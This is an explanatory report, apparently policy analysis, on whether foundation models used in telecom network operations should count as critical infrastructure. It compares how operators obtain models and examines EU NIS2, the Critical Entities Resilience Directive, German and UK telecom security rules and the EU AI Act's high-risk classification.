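# Should Foundation Models Used in Telecom Networks Be Classified as Critical Infrastructure?

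## What classifying a model as critical infrastructure would mean

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can use to build many different applications. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples, and the same model can answer a billing question, write software or read through equipment alarms. Telecom operators, the companies that run public phone and internet networks, have begun to use foundation models, usually from outside companies. Governments already treat telecom networks as critical infrastructure, a legal status for things that a society cannot easily do without. Whether that status should extend to the models, or to the companies that supply them, depends a good deal on what a regulator would be classifying.

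A telecom operator maintains radio masts, cables and the central systems (the "core") that connect calls and data. Staff in a network control centre watch for alarms around the clock, find the faults that caused them and change equipment settings to restore service. The operator also sells services, bills customers and answers complaints. A model can help with any of these tasks, but some failures do much more harm than others. A broken sales chatbot annoys customers, while a wrong setting in the core can cut off emergency calls.

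### Four routes into an operator's business

The simplest arrangement is for the operator's software to send requests over a network connection to a model on the provider's machines. The provider then decides nearly everything. Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations* policy for developers, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to the model fail after the retirement date. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster retirement. Models can be in service for only a short time by the standards of telecom equipment. Anthropic retired the version of Claude Opus 4.1 dated 5 August 2025 exactly one year later. The provider's terms also govern which prompts and answers it keeps, and an operator that wants a full record has to log the traffic on its own side.

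A government can override the notice period. On 12 June 2026, the White House directed Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic paused access for every user, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The company said it had to "abruptly disable" both models to ensure compliance, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*. Anthropic now lists Fable 5 as active again, and the model had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have built much on it. But a European operator that relied on it would have lost access that same day, regardless of the notice period in its contract.

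Operators can get many of the same models through a cloud company that resells them, which divides control between the developer and the cloud company. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, sets its own retirement dates for models on its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, it gives six months' notice for most models and 45 days for some, then removes them from all its regions. (One OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, follows OpenAI's terms instead.) During the notice period, a customer may lose access after 15 days without use, which could affect an operator that keeps an older model only as a backup. Microsoft, another reseller, reserves the right in its *Model retirements* to make an emergency retirement on shorter notice if a model has security or compliance problems.

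Bedrock customers have some control over whether AWS keeps logs. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting under which AWS stores no prompts or outputs, but Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 normally can't be used with it. Without an exemption, customers who use these models must let AWS keep their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may read them. AWS does not share this material with Anthropic, but Anthropic decides which customers can have an exemption, so a regulator would have to ask both companies who controls the logs.

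Operators also get models inside software they buy from network vendors or systems integrators. *Telecom foundation world models*, from the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson, proposes models for network management software that would predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it. TeckNexus, a trade site, describes a service-management system at O2 Telefónica that uses NVIDIA's tools to adapt foundation models to telecom work. An operator's control over such models depends on the contract and on where the vendor runs the model. If the vendor's software calls a hosted model, the operator may have no agreement with the model provider and may not learn when the vendor changes the model version.

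Running an open-weight model in-house moves most of the control to the operator. The developer publishes the model's trained parameters, and the operator runs a copy on its own machines. Orange (2025) announced that it would do this with OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and that it planned to use them for tasks including diagnosing complex network problems. OpenAI cannot switch those copies off, and Orange decides where the logs are stored. Orange also has to install any fixes itself.

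An in-house model still has an upstream developer. *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live* (Powell) describes a telecom model that AT&T made by further training Google's open-weight Gemma 4 on 400 billion tokens (fragments of words) of telecom material. A flaw in Gemma that survived the extra training would also be in AT&T's model.

One operator can use several routes at once. TelecomLead's *Orange taps OpenAI for enhancing innovation capabilities* reports that Orange also pays OpenAI directly for hosted models. OpenAI can withdraw the hosted models but not the copies in Orange's data centres.

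| Route | Who controls updates | Who controls logs | Who can shut the model down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model called directly | Provider | Provider, under its terms; the operator can keep its own copy | Provider, including on a government's order |
| Model resold by a cloud company | Provider makes new versions; the cloud usually sets retirement dates | Cloud and customer, within limits the provider sets | Cloud |
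| Model inside a vendor's software | Usually the vendor | Depends on the contract and on where the model runs | Vendor, and the provider if the vendor calls a hosted model |
| Open-weight model run in-house | Operator | Operator | Operator |

### An invented control centre

An invented example makes the legal choices easier to follow. The engineers in an operator's network control centre call a hosted model directly. The model reads alarms and performance figures, diagnoses the likely fault and drafts a configuration change that should fix it. In version A, an engineer checks each draft and approves or rejects it. In version B, an AI agent, meaning a program that lets the model act through software tools, applies the change itself.

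Systems like Version B exist, at least as designs and demonstrations. The agents in NVIDIA's *Generative and Agentic AI for Network Operations Centers* have tools for applying configuration changes, and customers can use models hosted by NVIDIA or run them on their own premises. In TM Forum's *Agentic NOC*, a proof of concept from a telecom industry association, agents restore service in under 60 minutes without a repair ticket, within guardrails and under human oversight. NGMN's *Agentic AI Based Operating Models*, from an alliance of operators, describes a phased path from early experiments to autonomous network operations.

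The model can fail this operator by being unavailable or by being wrong. If it is unavailable, the engineers in version A fall back on reading the alarms themselves, which works as long as enough of them stay in practice. Version B needs the same people in reserve but gives them much less practice. If the model is wrong, an engineer in version A has a chance to catch the bad change, though that chance may shrink after months of good drafts. In version B, the bad change is live before anyone has looked at it.

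### What "critical infrastructure" means in law

"Critical infrastructure" has no single legal meaning. In the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive, it covers an asset, facility, network or system, or a part of one, that is "necessary for the provision of an essential service". An essential service is crucial for vital societal functions, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. Cybersecurity falls under a companion directive, NIS2, adopted in 2022, which sets security and incident reporting duties for critical sectors, including telecom.

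The US Congress set what looks like a higher bar in 2001. The statute, whose official text is on GovInfo, covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual", but only those vital enough that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, 2026).

Neither definition excludes software, so a model could in principle qualify, but it is difficult to show that one matters enough. In version A, the network can run without the model, so it is hard to argue that the model is "necessary". In version B, the model might be necessary after a few years in which nobody has diagnosed a fault by hand. Under the American definition, one operator's loss of a diagnostic tool would hardly debilitate the country, but the sudden loss of a model that ran the control centres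 of every large operator might.

US experience also suggests some caution about lists of critical assets. A federal database of such assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. A later, much stricter list held 1,404 assets in 2021, but officials and industry told auditors that it was of little use. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy shifted over these years from protecting particular assets towards keeping functions going when some assets fail, and it now mixes the two. For a foundation model, the first approach means protecting the model, while the second means making sure the network can run without it, which would make the model less critical if it succeeded.

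### Four things a regulator can designate

Designation is a formal decision by a public authority to place a sector, company, service or technical component under a critical infrastructure regime.

The United States designates 16 sectors as critical infrastructure, each with at least one lead federal agency. Communications is one of them, but AI has no sector of its own. Sector status by itself mostly brings coordination and risk assessment, and the quality of that work varies. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, examined 17 AI risk assessments that lead agencies had written for these sectors. None fully evaluated the level of risk, because none measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be.

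European designations usually apply to companies, with each member state identifying the "critical entities" on its territory. A 2024 US presidential memorandum similarly called for a list of "systemically important entities", organisations that control infrastructure whose disruption could cascade across the country. Designating a company makes it clear who must answer to the regulator, but the designation can be too broad. Designating OpenAI, for example, could cover everything it supplies to Orange, including open-weight models that OpenAI no longer controls.

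A regulator can instead start from the service. The EU directive relies on a list of essential services, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists 55 "national critical functions". Under this approach, the rules depend only on the job the model does, so versions A and B could face different rules even though they use the same model.

Germany has the clearest example of designating a component. Under the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2025), the interior ministry can name an information technology product as a "critical component" if it performs a critical function in a critical facility and its failure could impair that facility or public security. The act has been in force since 6 December 2025, according to the law firm SZA's briefing *Aktuelle Entwicklungen im Bereich Cybersicherheit* (2026). An open-weight model on the operator's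 own servers looks like a product, but a hosted model looks more like a service, so it is much less clear that the ministry could name one. Another practical problem is that a decision about one model version could easily remain in force after that version is no longer used.

The hypothetical control centre raises four questions, and someone could reasonably say yes to one and no to the other three. Do AI developers as an industry need a lead agency? Should the state supervise this particular provider? Is fault repair a critical function, regardless of the tools engineers use? Is this model, in this job, essential to the network?

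### What a designation can bring

The consequences differ by regime, and no regime attaches all of them to everything it covers. The main ones are these:

- Security duties. The designated organisation has to assess its risks and take measures against them.
- Reporting. Under the EU directive, a critical entity should send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and, where relevant, a detailed report within a month. CISA proposed a mandatory reporting rule for larger American organisations in 2024 and was still collecting comments on it in early 2026.
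- Inspection. European authorities can inspect and audit critical entities, demand evidence and order them to fix violations.
- Government help. CISA offers free cybersecurity services. In the EU, the Commission can organise advisory missions to entities that serve six or more member states.
- Bans. The German interior ministry can forbid an operator to use a critical component if its use is likely to harm public order or security, for instance because a foreign government controls the manufacturer. An operator that goes to court must comply in the meantime.

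The effect of classification depends on which company carries the duty. The German ban binds the operator and affects the manufacturer only through lost sales. Inspection powers likewise cover only the organisation that the state has designated. If that is the operator in the invented example, inspectors can visit its control centre and ask how engineers check the model's drafts, but they cannot go to the provider and ask what changed in last month's version. If the provider is designated instead, they can ask about the version but will learn little there about whether this operator's engineers could cope without the model.

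### Five positions and three questions of fact

There are five main positions on what regulators should do:

- Hold the operator responsible. It already has duties under laws such as NIS2, and it should manage a model as it manages anything else it buys.
- Classify the use. Strict rules should apply where a model does a dangerous job, for example as a "safety component" under the EU AI Act, meaning a part whose function is safety or whose failure endangers people or property.
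- Designate individual suppliers. A regulator should pick out the few providers on which many operators depend and supervise them directly as critical suppliers.
- Make AI a critical infrastructure sector, with its own lead agency and its own channels for sharing information.
- Restrict untrusted suppliers. Governments should limit models from high-risk suppliers, those that a hostile state owns or can influence, as some have done with network equipment and as the European Commission proposed in January 2026 for critical sectors generally.

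Much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact. The first is how much networks rely on the models. If most control centres resemble version A, with engineers who can take over, the case for extending regulation beyond the operator is weak. The second is whether reliance on a few providers causes several operators to go down at once because they use the same model. No operator can prevent that alone, so evidence of it would favour supervising the suppliers. The third is whether incident reporting rules would reveal a model failure. The operator in version B might report an outage to the regulator as a "configuration error", without mentioning the model that wrote the configuration.

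## The case for holding the operator responsible

An operator decides which models to use, what jobs to give them and whether an engineer checks the results. The simplest position is that the operator should therefore answer for whatever a model does to its network, as it does for its routers and billing software. A telecom regulator already supervises the operator and can fine it. On this view, a model provider is one more supplier, and new critical infrastructure rules for models would mostly repeat duties that operators already have.

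The UK government's *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022* (2026), a response to a consultation on security guidance, comes close to this view. Ministers kept the guidance "intentionally technology agnostic". Operators may hand work to outside companies, including cloud companies, but they remain responsible for their networks' security and must hold those companies to account. The EU's NIS2 directive also makes operators responsible for their networks' security, although it regulates some of the suppliers too.

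### What NIS2 requires of an operator

NIS2 applies to operators through the national laws that implement it. It generally covers organisations in certain sectors that have at least 50 staff or more than about €10 million in annual turnover, but Article 2(2) extends it to every provider of a public network or a publicly available communications service, however small. Earlier EU telecom law already imposed security duties on operators of any size. NIS2 replaced those duties, so a size threshold would have released small operators from them.

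Size still affects supervision. Medium-sized and large operators are "essential entities", which authorities can inspect even without evidence of a breach. Small operators are usually "important entities", and authorities normally act only when they have such evidence.

The main duty is in Article 21, which requires operators to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the systems they use in their operations or to provide services. A model that processes alarms in a control centre is part of such a system, whoever owns the model. The directive also requires an "all-hazards approach", so operators must prepare for mistakes and breakdowns as well as attacks.

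Article 21(2) sets out ten minimum measures, and several readily apply to a model. The operator has to analyse its risks, which should include what the model could break. It needs business continuity plans, which should include a fallback for when the model is unavailable. It has to control access to its systems, which limits which ones an AI agent may use. It also has to buy, develop and maintain its systems securely.

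Article 21(2)(d) adds supply chain security, including the operator's relationships with its "direct suppliers or service providers". Article 21(3) requires the operator to consider each direct supplier individually, so a general policy on AI vendors would not be enough. The operator has to consider the supplier's specific weaknesses, the overall quality of its products and its cybersecurity practices, including how securely it develops software.

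Whether a model's developer counts as a "direct" supplier depends on how the operator gets the model. If the operator calls the developer's hosted model itself, the developer is a direct supplier. If it gets the same model through AWS, AWS is the direct supplier and the developer is one step further away. Likewise, when a network vendor builds the model into its software, the vendor is the direct supplier. The operator should still ask what is inside the product, since it has to judge the product's quality, but the directive does not clearly require a separate assessment of the developer. An operator that downloads an open-weight model may have only a standard licence from the developer, so the duty to acquire and maintain systems securely is probably more relevant than the duty on suppliers.

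Some risks are too large for one operator to assess. Under Article 22, a group of national authorities can work with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to assess a critical supply chain for the whole EU. The Commission first chooses which technology services, systems or products qualify. The assessment can cover technical risks and, where relevant, non-technical ones such as foreign influence over a supplier. Operators must then take the results into account under Article 21(3).

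The Commission could choose foundation models for such an assessment without classifying anything as critical infrastructure. A joint assessment could look at how many operators use the same provider, which no operator can see from its own contracts. But Article 22 gives the authorities no power to make a model provider change its product, so the operators would have to change their purchasing or add protections.

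The penalties fall on the operator too. Its management body must approve and oversee the security measures, and its members can be held liable for breaches. They must also take cybersecurity training. National law must set the maximum fine for essential entities at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and for important entities at no less than €7 million or 1.4%. An essential entity with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined €800 million. If earlier enforcement fails, authorities can also seek to bar an essential entity's chief executive temporarily from managerial functions. The board therefore has good reason to ask who approved version B of the control centre, in which an AI agent changes the network without waiting for an engineer.

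### Whether NIS2 covers the model provider as well

A model provider may have NIS2 duties of its own, because the directive also covers cloud companies and managed service providers.

A hosted model is probably a cloud service under NIS2, although the wording leaves room for argument. The directive defines a cloud service as one that gives customers on-demand administration of, and remote access to, a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", and its introductory text counts software and applications among those resources. A hosted model fits most of this definition quite well, because customers share the provider's machines, reach them over a network and can increase their use without asking anyone. A provider could object that its customers buy answers and do not administer any computing resources, but the same is true of much ordinary online software, and the introductory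 text explicitly includes software as a service.

The managed service category is a worse fit. It covers companies that help to install, manage, operate or maintain a customer's technology, through assistance or "active administration". A company that sells access to a general-purpose model does not manage anyone's network. A systems integrator that runs the fault-repair agent for the operator would fit the category, and so would a model provider that sold that service itself. A developer that only publishes open weights fits neither category, since it runs nothing for the operator.

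If a model provider does count as a cloud company, it must take its own Article 21 measures, which a 2024 Commission regulation spells out for cloud and managed service companies. The member state where the provider has its main EU establishment generally supervises it, and a provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative there. A Spanish regulator could therefore supervise an operator while an Irish regulator supervises the operator's model provider.

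These duties protect the provider's systems against events such as outages and break-ins, but they fit wrong answers much less well. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. If the model is online, secure and working as designed but misdiagnoses a fault, it is hard to say that any of these has been compromised on the provider's side; the incident happens later, on the operator's network.

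NIS2 partly supports the case for holding the operator responsible. It may already regulate the part of a hosted model that most resembles conventional infrastructure, and it leaves the company that deployed the model to judge what the model is fit for. But nobody has a clear duty under NIS2 to make the model more accurate, or to warn operators that a new version diagnoses certain faults less well.

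### Why the Critical Entities Resilience Directive adds little

An operator can also be a "critical entity" under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, the EU law on disruptions of every kind, from floods to sabotage. However, this status adds little protection for telecom networks because of Article 8. It exempts digital infrastructure, which includes telecom operators and cloud companies, from the directive's chapters on resilience measures, supervision and entities of particular European significance. Telecom operators therefore do not face the incident notices, inspections and advisory missions that other critical entities face under the directive.

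The EU did this to avoid regulating the same companies twice. NIS2's all-hazards approach covers the physical surroundings of network systems, so it already applies to a flooded data centre. Designating a company as a critical entity still has one direct effect, making it an essential entity under NIS2 regardless of its size. Member states may also pass stricter national rules.

The same would apply to a model provider. Even if a member state could identify one as a critical entity because it is a cloud company, the provider's duties would still come mainly from NIS2. EU critical infrastructure status would bring new duties for model providers only if the law changed.

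### The British rules

The UK regulates telecom security through the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, a set of regulations and a code of practice. The Act amended the Communications Act 2003 to require operators to identify and reduce the risk of "security compromises", prepare for them and limit the harm when they occur. A security compromise includes anything that compromises the availability, performance or functionality of a network, so a bad configuration change can qualify even if no attacker was involved. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine an operator up to 10% of its relevant turnover.

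The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 make these duties more specific for all but the smallest companies. Regulation 7, which deals with suppliers, goes further than NIS2 in several ways. It covers every outside company that supplies, provides or "makes available" products, services or facilities that help to provide the network. Operators must also manage risks from their suppliers' own suppliers, which clearly include a model developer behind a cloud company. The words "makes available" might even cover a developer that gives its model away, although the regulation relies heavily on contracts and a free download comes with few contractual terms.

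The operator must use its contracts to ensure that each supplier:

- takes appropriate measures to identify, disclose and reduce the risks that its product creates for the network;
- enables the operator to monitor everything the supplier does in relation to the network;
- cooperates in resolving incidents.

The operator also needs written plans for ending each contract safely. A company that runs a network must have, "at all times", a written plan for keeping it in normal operation if a supplier's goods or services stop. The operator in version B is therefore already breaking the law if it has no plan in case its provider goes offline. This is the strongest argument that the UK needs no new classification to deal with a model becoming unavailable.

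The code of practice gives the technical detail. The government put a revised draft before Parliament in June 2026, and either House then had 40 days to object, according to *Telecoms* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) issued the final text on 14 July, and it is now in force. The guidance in DSIT's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) applies to operators with a relevant turnover of at least £50 million, and smaller operators may choose to follow it.

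An operator can meet its legal duties without following the Code, but Ofcom can demand an explanation if it suspects that an operator is not following it, and courts must take the Code into account where it is relevant. DSIT's *Explanatory memorandum to the revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2026* (2026) states that the underlying law has not changed. The department expects the whole revision to cost each operator £1.9 million to £3.2 million initially and roughly £285,000 to £445,000 a year after that. Some of the new measures have deadlines as late as December 2029.

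#### What the Code covers without naming AI

The UK government's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026), a change log that compares the old text with the new, has no entry about AI or foundation models. The closest is a paragraph that refers operators to principles for securing machine learning from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's technical authority on the subject, and adds that these apply equally to automation. In its consultation response, the government described AI's benefits for telecom and the new risks it brings. The risks it singled out were attackers who use AI to find weaknesses in networks, a different problem from an operator's dependence on a model.

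The new guidance on automation nevertheless describes version B rather well. Automation is likely to be a "security critical function" if it can affect the whole network or a material part of it. It is also likely to be a "network oversight function", a component that oversees and controls the critical ones. DSIT tells operators to decide which activities are suitable for automation. They should consider how to check that outputs are as expected, and how easily they can reverse a failed change or return to a manual process. Each automated process must have a named owner.

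Stricter rules apply to tools in these categories. Operators must keep logs for security-critical functions for at least 13 months. They should monitor changes to oversight functions in real time and keep the number of ways to access those functions small, which could mean removing third parties' access. Version A, in which an engineer approves each draft, might fall outside these categories because the model cannot change anything by itself. The operator would need to show this, for example with a risk assessment. That would be harder to argue if all the engineers had come to trust the model.

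However, the Code's new guidance on automation comes with only one new technical measure, under which operators should use trusted and validated data and software in automation pipelines and check the outputs. Some respondents to the consultation thought a single high-level measure would be too vague to monitor, while others worried that operators would have to treat harmless tools as critical. The UK government declined to add measures after the consultation because it preferred to leave operators some flexibility. For a foundation model, nearly all of the difficulty is in how to "check that the outputs are as expected", and the measure does not explain how to do this when the model can write a different configuration each time.

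The guidance on cloud services is also new. Operators have to treat a cloud company as both a supplier and a "third-party administrator", meaning an outside partner with privileged access. They must understand how well they could operate if their cloud environment lost contact with the system that controls it. The Code also warns that an attacker who compromised an administrator with several customers could disrupt multiple UK networks at once. So the government has recognised the danger of shared suppliers, but it still relies on each operator's contracts and network design to address it.

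#### Enforcement so far

Holding operators responsible works only if they carry out their duties, and Ofcom's recent supervision provides mixed evidence on whether they do. Jackson (2026), in *Ofcom UK probe O2 Business over missing security compromise assessments*, reported that the regulator had opened an investigation into Daisy Communications on 27 November. The company, which serves businesses as O2 Business, could not produce the written risk assessments required for 2024 and 2025. Ofcom has not alleged an attack, nor has it yet concluded that Daisy broke the rules.

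Ofcom's industry-wide findings matter more for foundation models. Almost all operators had identified some security risks, but many had scattered the information across several documents, which made it hard to tell what they had assessed. Some assessments also gave too little attention to emerging threats and supply-chain risks. A foundation model from an outside company is both new and part of the supply chain, so it falls where these assessments were weakest. However, Ofcom discovered the problem through routine supervision under existing powers, before any known harm, which is roughly how supporters of operator responsibility expect the system to work.

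### The control centre under both sets of rules

Suppose the invented control centre is in a country that applies NIS2, and the operator has a sister company in the UK with the same setup. Both call a hosted model directly. Before connecting the model to real alarms, each company should find out how the provider secures its systems and handles incidents, when it changes or retires models, where it processes data, and who else helps deliver the service.

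DSIT advises UK operators that they usually don't need to share live network data with a supplier, and that they often need to sanitise or anonymise the data before they do. A hosted model needs some of that data to diagnose a fault, so the operator has to decide how much detail it can remove before the diagnosis becomes useless. If the provider would hold data about large parts of the network outside the UK, the decision should normally go to the operator's board. Engineers' privileged workstations may connect only to internet services that are essential to their operation, so an engineer should not open a chatbot on the machine that controls the core network unless it meets that test. These restrictions make a model on the operator's own servers more attractive, although the operator then has to secure and update it.

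The table shows how far a contract for a hosted model is likely to go. Terms vary, and a large customer may get more.

| What the operator needs | Source of the duty | What a contract can usually provide | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the supplier's risks | NIS2 Article 21(3); UK regulation 7(4) | Security certificates, test summaries and incident notices | A full account of the model's training and weaknesses |
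| Records for investigations | UK regulation 7(4); 13-month rule in the Code | The right to log its own requests and the model's answers | A reliable explanation of why the model gave an answer |
| Control over changes | NIS2 Article 21(2)(e); the Code | A fixed model version until its retirement date | A veto over retirement |
| Continued operation | NIS2 Article 21(2)(c); UK regulation 7(5) | Notice periods and compensation for outages | Protection against a government order |
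| A safe exit | UK regulation 7(4); the Code | A right to leave if the provider fails to fix security problems | A replacement that behaves identically |

Control over changes may be the most awkward item. Under the revised Code, the UK government wants all updates to be under the operator's control. This is easy enough with router software, which an operator can test and then install when it chooses. With a hosted model, the provider can change the underlying software and hardware without changing the version's name, and it will eventually retire the version. An operator can reduce the problem by regularly testing the model on old faults with known answers and by keeping a second model ready, but the provider still controls the updates.

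Some items in the last column are impossible for anyone. No provider can fully explain every answer its model gives, and designating the company as critical infrastructure would not change that. The operator should instead limit what the model may do. For instance, it could let the agent restart a single radio mast but require an engineer's approval for anything in the core. This part of the case for operator responsibility is strong because only the operator knows its network well enough to set such limits.

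Other information exists, but the operator does not have it. The provider may know that three other operators reported the same kind of bad diagnosis last week, or that most of a country's control centres send requests to the same data centre. Its confidentiality duties to other customers may prevent it from sharing this. An operator could meet every requirement of NIS2 and the UK rules and still not know that its fallback provider depends on the same cloud region as its main one.

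### One operator against a large provider

The usual objection to this position is that operators lack the bargaining power it assumes. Rules for operators work through their contracts with suppliers, and a model provider with customers in every industry has little reason to rewrite its contract for one telecom company. Notice periods and data retention rules, for example, are mostly standard terms. Under UK law, an operator with a turnover of £50 million has the same supplier duties as one with a turnover of £20 billion, but it has less power to negotiate with providers.

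If the provider refuses a contract term that the law effectively requires, the operator faces the fine, while the provider loses at most a sale. Competition can make this worse, because rivals that accept the provider's terms and cut their costs gain an advantage over a more careful operator.

Supporters of operator responsibility have a fairly good reply. An operator has no legal right to any particular model, so if a provider's terms are inadequate, the operator should use the model for a less dangerous task or not use it at all. If a regulator enforces this consistently, every operator in the country can tell providers that it cannot legally sign without certain clauses, and providers that want telecom customers will have to offer them. Operators could also agree on model clauses through their trade associations, within the limits of competition law.

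Large operators also need not accept a provider's terms for every task. Orange, for example, has decided to run open-weight models on its own machines as well as buying hosted ones. For a job like fault diagnosis, a somewhat weaker model that the operator controls may be safer than a better one that could become unavailable. Smaller operators will find this harder because they have fewer people who can run and test a model, but they can buy the service from an integrator that NIS2 already covers.

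Regulators could also make more use of the present rules than they seem to. Under the UK Code, operators should record when suppliers fail to meet their security obligations. Ofcom could collect those records and ask every large operator which models it uses and for what. It could then see whether several networks depend on one provider, without designating anyone.

The reply works best for terms a provider could easily offer, such as longer notice, better incident reports and a right to keep logs. It works less well for access to the provider's internal tests, which may be commercially sensitive. It does not help once Ofcom has found that the operators all depend on the same company. Ofcom could press them to diversify, but the telecom security rules would give it no direct way to make the provider more resilient. The UK government has refused to bring AI companies into its cyber bill, so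 for now the contract is the main way to influence them.

### How little telecom rules say about AI

A second objection is that telecom law was written for a different kind of technology. *AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene, 2025) tested this by comparing the law of ten countries, chosen for their importance, geographic spread and variety of legal systems: China, the United States, India, Japan, Indonesia, Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom, Nigeria and Australia. The lead author works for India's Department of Telecommunications.

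The researchers read each country's main laws and policies on telecom, cybersecurity, data protection and, where any existed, AI. They looked for explicit or implicit treatment of AI failures, transparency, automated decisions, incident reporting and accountability. Their reading was qualitative and produced no score for ranking the countries.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the four areas of law were largely separate, with little coordination between them. Telecom rules in particular contained little on AI and focused on familiar problems such as unauthorised access and data breaches. Most of the frameworks covered AI-specific problems only to a limited extent. These problems include bias, opaque decisions and model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from those in its training data. China, for example, requires companies to report a major data security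 incident within two hours and has detailed regulations on generative AI, but the researchers found no dedicated system there for reporting AI incidents in telecom networks.

The study is good evidence that telecom rules rarely mention AI, but weaker evidence that they fail to cover it. Regulation 7 does not mention routers either, yet it applies to a company that supplies them. The study also appeared in November 2025, before Germany's NIS2 law took effect and the UK revised its Code. The Code's new guidance on automation shows how a rule can cover an AI agent without using the term.

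But general wording leaves a lot for each operator to work out. Neither NIS2 nor the automation guidance in the UK Code expressly requires an operator to retest a foundation model after a version change, record which version proposed a configuration or measure whether its engineers can still diagnose faults unaided. A careful operator could infer all three from its existing duties, but some probably wouldn't, given the weaknesses Ofcom found in some operators' risk assessments. Regulators could supply much of the missing detail through guidance on existing duties, which would be quicker than creating a new class of critical infrastructure.

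## The case for classifying the use and not the model

Telecom law mostly leaves each operator to work out which of its AI tools are dangerous. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that covers AI in every industry, answers part of that question in advance because it classifies AI systems by use. A system is a complete application, such as a fault-repair tool, and the foundation model is only one part of it. The same model can therefore be high-risk in one system and almost unregulated in another.

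Classifying the use suits a general-purpose technology fairly well. The rules for an operator's control centre do not apply to its billing chatbot, and the classification stays valid when the provider retires a model version.

The Act allows high-risk systems, but the provider of such a system has to manage its risks, document the system, and make sure that it keeps logs, allows human oversight and is accurate, robust and secure. Companies that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, have lighter duties, such as monitoring it. Providers of infrastructure systems check their own compliance, since biometrics is the only listed area in which an outside assessor may be needed.

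### The high-risk test

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs outside safety checks, such as a lift, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. A control centre tool would normally come under the annex. Point 2 covers safety components used in managing and operating "critical digital infrastructure" or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

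The test starts with the system's intended purpose, which depends on the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a provider that presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything as intending high-risk uses too. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. But if the provider consistently excludes them and an operator uses the system as a safety tool anyway, the operator takes on the provider's duties.

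The infrastructure also has to qualify. Public telecom networks and services, cloud services and data centres are all on the list. However, the European Commission adds that the system is high-risk only if a member state has identified the company using it as a "critical entity" under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. That status means little for telecom operators under the directive itself, but it would determine whether the high-risk rules apply. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same system would fall outside those rules at an operator without the status.

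The legal basis for this extra condition looks weak. The AI Act borrows the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers an asset or network that is necessary for an essential service, whether or not a government has put its owner on a list. The condition also creates a practical problem, because a supplier may not know which customers are listed as critical entities. The Commission answers that a critical entity can demand a compliant system in its procurement documents without explaining why.

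The hardest part is deciding what counts as a safety component. Under the Act, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property (the function test), or if its failure would endanger them (the failure test). The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that makes the burner in a household gas appliance more efficient. The system has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide.

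For infrastructure, the Commission relies almost entirely on the function test. It draws on Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory text, which describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property. The recital excludes tools used only for cybersecurity. In the draft guidelines, the Commission narrows this further, and requires a system to protect people or property by protecting the infrastructure's physical integrity. It lists six functions that qualify:

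- detecting situations that could lead directly to physical harm;
- detecting a need for maintenance that is essential to safety;
- preventing physical harm;
- controlling or limiting it;
- reducing its consequences;
- supervising another system that performs a safety function.

Recital 55 also describes safety components as "not necessary in order for the system to function". A fire alarm fits this description because a data centre can run without one, but a model that an operator needs to keep its network running fits it badly. The more a network depends on a model, the less the model resembles a safety component, even though dependence is the main reason to call something critical infrastructure.

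Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system on the list if the system performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions for people to review, or prepares for an assessment. The Commission interprets all four conditions narrowly. A system that looks up relevant rules for an official can count as preparatory, but one that recommends a specific decision cannot. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure because a system that directly protects a facility does more than these minor tasks.

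### Telecom and electricity compared

The European Commission gives examples for each kind of infrastructure. The most relevant ones are in this table.

| AI system | High-risk in the draft? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It protects people and the building |
| Telecom and cloud tools for trouble tickets, network optimisation or load prediction | No | They improve service and have no direct safety function |
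| Detection of anomalies in a power grid, to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports decisions about critical functions |
| Warnings of a coming power outage | No | Staff decide what to do, and other precautions exist |
| Forecasts of grid imbalances | No | The link to possible harm is indirect |
| Traffic control that gives some road users priority | Yes | A failure could cause crashes or block ambulances |

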